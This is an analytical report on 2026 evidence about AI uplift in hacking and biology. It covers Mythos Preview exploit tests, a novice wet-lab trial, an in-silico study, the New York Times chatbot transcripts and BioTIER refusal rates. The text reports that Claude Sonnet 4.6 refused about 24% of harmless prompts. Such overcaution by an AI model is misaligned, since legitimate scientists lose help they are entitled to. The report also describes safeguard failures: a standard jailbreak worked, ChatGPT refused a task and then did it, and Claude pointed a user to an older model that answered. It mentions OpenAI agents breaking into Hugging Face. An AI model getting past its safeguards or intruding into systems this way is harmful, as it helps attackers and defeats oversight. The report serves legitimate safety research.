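The two versions explain part of the public disagreement. Critics who considered Mythos Preview about as good as GPT-5.5 were often right about the early version. Some then argued that releasing Mythos Preview would do little harm, because GPT-5.5 was already public and had caused no catastrophe. The ExploitBench results weaken that argument, since the two models differed most in the ability that worried Anthropic.

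They also address part of Marcus's first objection, that one test had run without "sandboxing", which isolates a browser from the rest of the computer. ExploitBench keeps standard protections on, but its highest score requires control only inside the sandbox, so even that score does not show that the model could take over the whole machine. Anthropic had described separate exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox, and a critic at a rival company called them "genuinely sophisticated".

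Progress that follows a trend is reassuring only if the trend is slow. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved them all.

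Marcus made a similar case for calm in May, after the research non-profit METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people 16 hours. ClawdBytes' *The Great Benchmark Freakout* (2026) summarised his response as "cold water on the panic". METR's result is only indirect evidence about hacking because it measures software development. Marcus's scepticism about children and power grids still looks sound, because nobody had tested anything like that. His description of Mythos Preview as incremental fits its general abilities better than its skill at building exploits.

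### Similar finds with smaller models

Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. His team gave eight small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest model, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, although another came close.

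Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. If cheap models can recognise a flaw once they see the right piece of code, a company can use them to scan all its code and does not need the most powerful model.

However, Fort's test removed much of the difficulty. Mythos Preview had to search a whole program, while the small models received the relevant function. The OpenBSD question also contained a hint about where to look. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaws unaided.

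A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after programmers had fixed it. Fort's team tested six models three times each on the faulty code and on the repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that labeled all code unsafe would also have scored perfectly on the faulty code. If that false alarm rate held across a program with 10,000 sound functions, people would have to check more than 6,000 false reports.

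*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a security-testing specialist, describes a closer comparison. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, gave several models the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities, without further hints. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when the researchers pointed them to the right function.

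AISLE's later results are stronger evidence for its case. Its complete system rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheaper models, although the company did not claim that it had rediscovered the OpenBSD one. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system also found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its scan. Mythos Preview was therefore not the only effective way to find serious flaws. But a specialist company's complete system is very different from a small model that anyone can use.

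Expert criticism can lose its caveats on the way to the public as easily as a company's warning can. In its headline, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said that small open models had found the same bugs, without mentioning that researchers had first isolated the code. Marcus and Newport also cited AISLE's study.

### One flaw in curl and 271 in Firefox

Results from real software were apparently the opposite. On 21 April, Mozilla announced that an early version of Mythos Preview had helped it find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, all fixed in the latest release. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number "extraordinary", although the LessWrong essay cites him among those who considered the announcement marketing.

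Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. In May, he wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) that he had expected a long list from Mythos Preview's scan of curl. The scan produced five reports, and his team confirmed only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools at finding flaws and called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

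Defenders of the model replied that curl is small, heavily tested software that other AI tools had already searched. That is true, but it does not fully explain the result, because AISLE later found six more vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had missed, after Stenberg's team had repaired the one it found. The two companies may have spent very different amounts of computing time on the search, so the comparison does not settle which system is better.

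The same uncertainty affects the Firefox figure. Mozilla may have searched much harder when it found 271 flaws than when it found 22, so the twelvefold increase may not be entirely due to a better model. Epoch AI saw this problem across the industry. In 21 organisations, including participants in Anthropic's project, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Either a better model or the large sums that companies were suddenly spending on the search could have caused the rise. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models with part of the work.

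The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quoted Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. The model's advantage was that no human team could have found so many so quickly.

Epoch AI judged in June that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was uncertain. The model probably produced fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, instead named the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. Epoch AI's conclusion is better supported, because the effect of the extra spending is unknown.

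Stenberg received another batch of reports in November 2026, when an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say which model it had used. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but only five of these were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. He considered the reports high in quality but thought the service labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Some of the difference arose because his team had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Totals such as "thousands of vulnerabilities" therefore depend partly on who decides what qualifies.

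### The charge that the warnings were marketing

Anthropic stood to gain from both announcements. The espionage report advised companies to defend themselves with AI, which Anthropic sells. The Mythos announcement brought worldwide attention to a model that large companies would later pay to use. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that readers should treat model releases as advertising aimed at customers and investors. It adds that this does not make everything in them false.

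Anthropic also had to admit that spies had misused its product, and it gave up general sales of its strongest model for a time. These drawbacks make pure invention less likely, but they don't rule out exaggeration. Usage credits also cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash, and they introduce customers to the product.

A company's interest in publicity can weaken its warning as evidence of danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is unusually dangerous. A company that likes publicity might issue a warning 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 60% of the time if it isn't. Its warning should raise the reader's estimate to 60%. If the company would warn in every case, the estimate should stay at 50%. It should fall only if the company is more likely to warn about harmless models than dangerous ones, and there is little reason to expect that.

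A motive therefore makes Anthropic's word less informative, but it doesn't make its claim false. The same applies to the critics' interests. AISLE competes with Anthropic's security work, and Schneier, who cited AISLE's study when he called Mythos marketing hype, is an adviser to AISLE, according to the LessWrong essay. Those interests are a reason to look closely at how AISLE ran its experiment. The experiment's weakness is its use of isolated code, which would be a weakness regardless of who had paid for it.

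Tests by AISI and others indicate that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, so readers don't have to take Anthropic's word for it. The tests support limiting access at first, although they don't show that a public release would have caused a disaster. Anthropic kept some restrictions after the publicity had faded. In October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who wanted its models' advanced hacking abilities with fewer safeguards. This is consistent with sincere concern, but also with wanting to sell a profitable product to specialists.

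The espionage report is harder to judge because its central figure, the share of the work Claude did, still comes from Anthropic alone. Later events, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, made such a campaign more believable, but they cannot show how much Claude did in September 2025. Anthropic has continued to report misuse, and Malpedia, a German research institute's catalogue of malicious software, links 37 numbered groups to a September 2026 report by the company. Anthropic's records of what those groups did remain private.

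## The 2026 laboratory trial that found no clear uplift

Testing whether a chatbot helps an untrained person do biology is much slower than checking a software flaw, because researchers need a laboratory, weeks of supervised work and enough volunteers to tell a real effect from luck. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published the first large trial of this kind in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, about half with AI and half with only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

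### How the trial worked

RAND and OpenAI had tested in 2024 whether AI helped people write plans and answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether it helped them make something. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.)

The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so "novice" often meant a biology student with little laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models included Claude Opus 4, the subject of Anthropic's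 precautionary warning in May 2025. Refusals may have hidden some of the models' knowledge in RAND's exercise, but this was less likely in the trial because its versions ran without safety classifiers.

Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The middle three were the core tasks and together resemble the route from a genetic sequence to a working virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

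Before the work began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. They also settled their statistical tests before learning who had been in which group.

### Four people against five

The percentages represent 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the rates would have been 6.5% and 6.6%, and with two more, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

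If AI made no difference, the AI group would still get at least four of the nine successes by chance about 76% of the time. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, a 17% success rate, to show a statistically significant advantage. A trial with so few successes can easily miss a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that this one had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, here a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect.

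Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

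The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the clearest gap in growing cells. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% for the AI group against 63%, and the probability fell to 2.5%, below the threshold.

That second result calls for some caution. The researchers tested four tasks separately and did not correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, which was at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4 study, would have lowered the significance threshold to 1.25%, which the result would not have met. Excluding participants who dropped out can also make randomly assigned groups less comparable. But the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, which makes a real benefit on this task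 more likely.

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The AI group fell behind only on the last step in assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through one step after another, and a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead.

### What "1.4 times" means

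Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model estimates that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose 20% of novices complete some task with the internet alone. With AI, that would fall to 15% at the lower end of the interval, rise to 28% at the central estimate, and rise to 52% at the upper end. The interval includes a decrease in success, no effect, and an increase that would matter a great deal. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, so a small benefit is a better guess than none, but the trial did not establish one.

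The same model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32, although the AI group did slightly worse on that measure. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the tasks where more people succeeded. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data if AI's effect is similar across tasks. It is less reliable if AI helps people keep cells alive but misleads them about DNA, and the participants' results suggest that something like this may have happened.

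From the paper's abstract, a journalist could accurately report either that AI made no significant difference or that it raised success on a typical task by an estimated 40%, but either report would be incomplete without the uncertainty interval. The firmest conclusion is that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks, which most experts got wrong.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists expected 30% and 40%, the least accurate forecasts of the three groups, but there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be chance.

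### Success at a computer

A second study published that month found a large benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it.

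After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times accuracy without it. The effect is still large, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small one.

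On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, and expert virologists scored 22%. The comparison between the two novice groups is more reliable than the comparison with the experts, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample.

Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models are unlikely to explain the different results. The tasks are a better explanation, because a novice can submit a model's answer to a written question without understanding it but has to carry out a laboratory procedure himself. In Zhang's study, models working alone often outscored the novices they assisted, for example by 61% to 42% on one set of laboratory biology questions. The study partly measured how willing people were to accept answers they could not check.

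Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory. A model can beat a human on a hard test with a score of 61%, but one wrong choice may ruin a procedure. A model that gets each of five necessary choices right 80% of the time will get all five right only about a third of the time. Experts also write the test questions and describe the problem in the correct terms. A novice with a dish of dying cells must first notice that something is wrong, then know which details to mention.

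AI made no clear difference on one of Zhang's tasks, a long virology design problem on which participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without. All participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to add because participants had to read the paper rather than search for information. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

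According to the paper's opening summary, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. The main text says only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who never mentioned the subject.

Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to laboratory work an urgent open question. Scale AI, whose researchers led the study with SecureBio, also notes in its summary that people would still have to act on such knowledge in the real world.

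### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

Sceptics of the danger usually attribute this gap to tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Even moving liquid from one container to another takes practice. She argues that if the hard part is physical skill, AI can provide only limited help for now. Lentzos and colleagues had made a similar case against the alarming headlines of 2023 and 2024.

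Some of the trial's results fit this argument. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including every AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

Other results count against a strong version of the argument. Without AI or a teacher, 78% of the internet group learned to measure liquids to the required standard, and 55% learned to grow cells, a skill traditionally learned from a mentor. Far fewer people in either group managed to assemble DNA, which depended heavily on choosing the right pieces and materials and so required correct information at least as much as manual skill.

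The models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, published in November (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The analysis gives the example of a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them. Hong and colleagues had seen signs of the problem earlier. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

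This weakens the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. To test that idea properly, researchers would have to give novices correct advice and see whether they still failed. Many of these novices had bad advice, so they may have failed because of the instructions, their own lack of skill, or both. The cause matters for the future because a developer can correct a model's knowledge faster than a novice can acquire years of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues' chart shows the accuracy of advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026 models.

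But the transcripts do not show that better advice would have been enough. Only 18% of the internet group, which had no chatbot to mislead it, succeeded at assembling DNA. Some of those who failed may have chosen the wrong materials too, while others may have chosen correctly and made mistakes at the bench. A novice also might not understand a newer model's better answers, trust them or carry them out.

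Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio in October. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so society should not rely on people's inexperience for protection. The trial supports their view that novices can learn some basic skills quickly, but it offers less support for the idea that those skills are enough. Only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, even though Active Site had built and stocked the laboratory for them. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the separate steps, which nobody in the trial had to do.

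### Funding and reception

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its co-authors for METR (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, funded it together with two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff at several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped design and run the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

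These developers sell the models that the trial tested, so readers have reason to look for bias. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance and concealed the groups from the judges, which left little opportunity to influence the result. They did lower the standard for virus production after the work had ended, but before they knew which group would benefit.

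People who doubted the danger could now point to a controlled trial in a real laboratory. The METR post concludes that the risk from current AI in biology was lower than most experts had thought from test scores alone. Among forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, the median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell slightly, from 0.3% before the result to 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

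People who took the danger more seriously emphasised the positive trend across tasks, the bad advice that newer models might correct, and the participants' inexperience with AI. The METR post warns that such trials may underestimate what a model can do for someone who uses it well. For example, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image. This explanation is plausible but unproven. In the trial, participants who used AI more or uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells.

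The two February papers received some attention from specialists. A University of Virginia blog post, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), called them the most rigorous attempts yet to assess the risk of AI in biology empirically, and considered them together rather than favoring one.

General press coverage of the laboratory trial seems to have been thin. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported it in May, three months after publication. Despite its headline, the article gave the result clearly, including that four people completed the core tasks with AI and five without it. It also quoted Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, who said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The article was less helpful about Zhang's study, because it compared the assisted novices' 28% with the experts' 22% rather than with the 5% that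 novices scored without AI, which is the comparison that measures uplift.

In November a Hindustan Times feature on AI and medicine quoted Zhang's paper as saying it was unclear whether models gave novices any uplift. The quoted sentence introduced the problem, and the paper went on to report a large effect. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a specialist newsletter, listed the transcript analysis among eight articles and summarised it with the sentence SecureBio had used as its subtitle.

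### What nobody has tested with newer models

The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The METR post proposes repeating such trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that developers run before each release. It describes finding a capable team as a bigger obstacle than cost.

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so it is unknown whether the better advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found would lead to more successful experiments. New tests of the models themselves do not answer this. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October benchmark for planning DNA assembly, checks the plans in a simulator and states that it does not directly measure whether models improve results in the laboratory.

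The trial also did not show how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. They start with more skill and can recognise more of a model's mistakes, so the result for novices may be a poor guide to theirs. The METR post argues that researchers should start designing studies of experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the trial would show. The median prediction was that 7% of novices using 2026 AI models would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. When asked to suppose that 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the forecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%.

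## The New York Times transcripts of April 2026

On 29 April 2026 the *New York Times* published Gabriel Dance's investigation *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, which drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had given the newspaper. Outlets in countries including Chile, Greece and Malaysia reprinted or retold it. Malaysia's The Star carried a syndicated copy, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. The laboratory trial published in February, which unlike the investigation had a comparison group, received little general press coverage.

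### How the story was made

The article opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot told him how to make a well-known pathogen resistant to treatment, and how to release it to kill the most people with the least chance of being caught. Relman told the Times that the chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

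Relman would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He also asked the paper to leave out the pathogen and other details to avoid inspiring an attack. The article gives the exchange in Relman's words, and it is unclear from the article whether Dance read a transcript.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, supplied most of the conversations the article describes. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and by the Times's account he prepared the test tubes for the 2023 White House demonstration. He questioned the chatbots sometimes in an assumed role and sometimes as himself. ChatGPT advised him on spreading biological material over a city, Google's Gemini ranked threats to livestock by economic damage, and Anthropic's Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin against rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt the toxin to people fairly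 easily. He withheld other conversations because he considered them too dangerous to share.

Another scientist, who stayed anonymous because he feared for his career, had asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic. The 8,000-word response contained errors, but he believed it could still have helped someone with bad intentions considerably.

The Times then showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, which was the closest the article came to an independent check. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The Star's copy of the article attributes no other direct judgement of the chats to a named reviewer. It mentions that "others" cited published research,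 but does not report how many of the seven thought the answers were accurate or how many thought they were dangerous.

The New York Times also disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason to read its treatment of ChatGPT with care, although the article's coverage of Google was at least as harsh.

### What a transcript can prove

The three companies told the Times that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations was publicly available. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act. OpenAI denied that its example would "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

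Google's point about public information is weaker than it sounds, because public facts can still take a person months to find, sort and connect. A chatbot that does this in a minute may be a real help, depending on how far the same person would have got without it. Neither the companies nor the scientists who accused them compared what a person could do with and without the chatbot.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, describe this as a general weakness of red-teaming. Testers usually stop once harmful text appears, and their reports rarely include what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. The paper recommends measuring how well people alone, the AI system alone, and people using the system do on the same harmless stand-in task. Uplift is then people's score with AI divided by their score without it. Anthropic used this ratio to judge its 2025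 trial of written plans.

Testing an AI system alone shows whether its users are getting as much from it as they could. If people score 50 out of 100 with a chatbot that would have scored 60 by itself, they are not using its full ability. A transcript contains neither of these scores, nor the score of people working without the chatbot. At most it is an ungraded sample of what the chatbot can write when an expert asks the questions. Zhang and colleagues ran a computer-based study with a control group. They also recorded participants' best guesses, confidence and notes at regular intervals, which let them follow how answers developed.

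By Relman's account, the chatbot contributed ideas on questions he hadn't thought to ask, so he wasn't simply steering it towards the dangerous material. But he could recognise at once that the ideas were good, and a novice might have been just as impressed by bad ones.

The article also omits how many conversations the scientists had to collect the dozen or so worth showing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of requests, someone who tries 300 times will get about three such answers, and has a 95% chance of getting at least one. If it gives one half the time, six requests will produce about three, and the transcripts could look identical. The missing count matters a great deal for comparing companies, but less than it seems for judging the threat from an attacker, who can also try 300 times.

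Several scientists in the article considered practical skill the real barrier. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and asked whether an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. In the 2026 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better on the main measure, which supports his view. But Palacios also told the Times that he was concerned about AI in the hands of experienced people. That concern fits with Kuhn's comment that, for someone who can already grow a virus, the harder problem may be turning it into a weapon.

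The testers and the sceptics disagree less than the article's structure suggests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, distinguishes between lone attackers, organised groups and states. Lone attackers gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but lack of expertise and physical skill still holds them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information is more useful to them. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a small gain could have larger consequences. The review recommends measuring uplift separately for each kind of user, and also for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Esvelt's and Relman's chats were largely about planning, which the trial of novices at a laboratory bench did not test. The trial therefore can't refute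 Kuhn's view, though the transcripts can't confirm it either.

### What the transcripts show about safeguards

A transcript is much better evidence about refusals, because one dangerous answer proves that a safeguard can fail, even without a comparison group.

The Times reported that ChatGPT told Esvelt it would not help him model the spread of biological material because such work was too easy to misuse, and then did it anyway. The material was harmless, but that detail appears well below the article's first, more alarming description of what seems to be the same exchange. Reporters also tried a standard jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, and ChatGPT discussed details of the virus from the White House demonstration. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence".

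Claude refused to discuss a certain crop disease but suggested continuing with an earlier version of Claude, which then described the conditions in which the disease would do the most damage. Sanderford said the switch was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. That policy is reasonable if the older model contains less of that information, but here it answered the question that the newer one had refused.

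In July, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reported a systematic test of how often such failures happen, covering 52 models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, of which 398 ask for material that a model should refuse to give the general public and 144 are harmless. The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times. Across the models, refusal rates on the 398 prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%.

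They repeated the test on four leading models a few weeks later, with the same prompts and grading:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

A model's name is therefore a poor guide to its safeguards, which can change considerably within weeks. This partly supports Google's account. The company told the Times that its newest models no longer answered the "more serious" requests and that Esvelt's chats came from an earlier Gemini. In May, after Google said this, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered more than half of the hazardous prompts, but that may not contradict Google's statement, which was about particular requests.

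SecureBio, which built the test, describes Gemini's change as an "almost 30% increase" in its summary for general readers, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The rate rose by 28 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

The test has limits that are directly relevant to the Times's examples. It uses single English-language questions without jailbreaks, so it misses failures that appear only in a long conversation or when a user tricks the model. It counts an answer as a failure whether or not the content is correct, and Marshall and colleagues state that it does not measure uplift. Several AI firms helped pay for its development, but the funders had no part in the analysis.

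Esvelt wants companies to censor a wider range of biology for everyone except approved users. The results suggest that this could block harmless requests too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most hazardous prompts, also refused about 24% of the harmless ones, mostly those closest to dangerous subjects. Gemini improved with almost no increase in such refusals, so better safeguards need not block legitimate work. Marshall and colleagues propose a version of Esvelt's scheme in which models refuse the most dangerous requests from nearly everyone but answer some others for verified scientists. Checking a scientist's identity is easier than checking her intentions. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a later Times report by Volz, described Anthropic as unable to tell whether some users' research was legitimate.

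Stricter rules at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would also not cover other companies' models that anyone can download. The most cautious downloadable model in the test refused only 47.1% of the hazardous prompts. SecureBio argues that even strong safeguards give little practical security if a capable, permissive model is freely available. The chats that the Times attributed to named products all came from those three companies, so its readers learned nothing about how often the downloadable models refuse.

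### Which caveats survived the retelling

One of the alarming headlines that Lentzos and colleagues complained about in 2024 was a question in *Foreign Policy*: "Can chatbots help you build a bioweapon?" The 2026 Times headline made the stronger claim that chatbots told scientists how to make biological weapons. That is defensible as a description of the chats, but it also implies that the instructions would work, which nobody had tested.

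The text was more careful. The seventh paragraph of The Star's copy includes the view of most experts that a major biological attack remains unlikely, and the objections about practical skill and the companies' denials follow several paragraphs later. Other outlets then had to decide what to keep:

| Version | Most experts think a major attack unlikely | Companies deny the answers enable harm | An attacker still needs practical skill or expertise |
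|---|---|---|---|
| The Star (syndicated copy) | In the text | In the text | In the text |
| Ynetnews | In the text and a photo caption | In the subheading and the text | In the text |
| SFist | Missing | In the text | In the text |
| Newser | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| OECD | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The Israeli site Ynetnews covered the story best, in *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. It put the companies' denial directly under the headline, where people who read no further would still see it, and reported that the virus instructions were not fully accurate. But it omitted that ChatGPT had modelled a harmless material. It also said that "several experts" considered the risk "no longer theoretical", a phrase that does not appear in the syndicated text.

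SFist, a San Francisco news site, covered the story the day it appeared. Its article included the companies' replies and ended by discussing the need for expertise and the benefits of AI for medicine.

Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) reduced the article to two paragraphs under a subheading about chatbots "quietly teaching how to build bioweapons". Lack of space doesn't fully explain the missing caveats, because Newser included Relman's "deviousness and cunning", Nelson's wooden fence and a line from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some of this material appears lower in the article than the sentence about an attack being unlikely. The quotation in the headline is from Amodei in January and concerns biology as a field of risk, not the transcripts.

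An automated summary from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, went further still. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI, and its entry *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* was written by an AI system. The entry is labelled as AI-written and as not representing the organisation's official views. It calls the chatbots' plans "actionable" without mentioning that the companies disputed this. It also classifies the story as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred or an AI system has directly contributed to it, partly because the Times had mentioned an arrest in India. Researchers who count incidents in such a database could therefore count a newspaper's interviews with scientists as a case of AI harming people.

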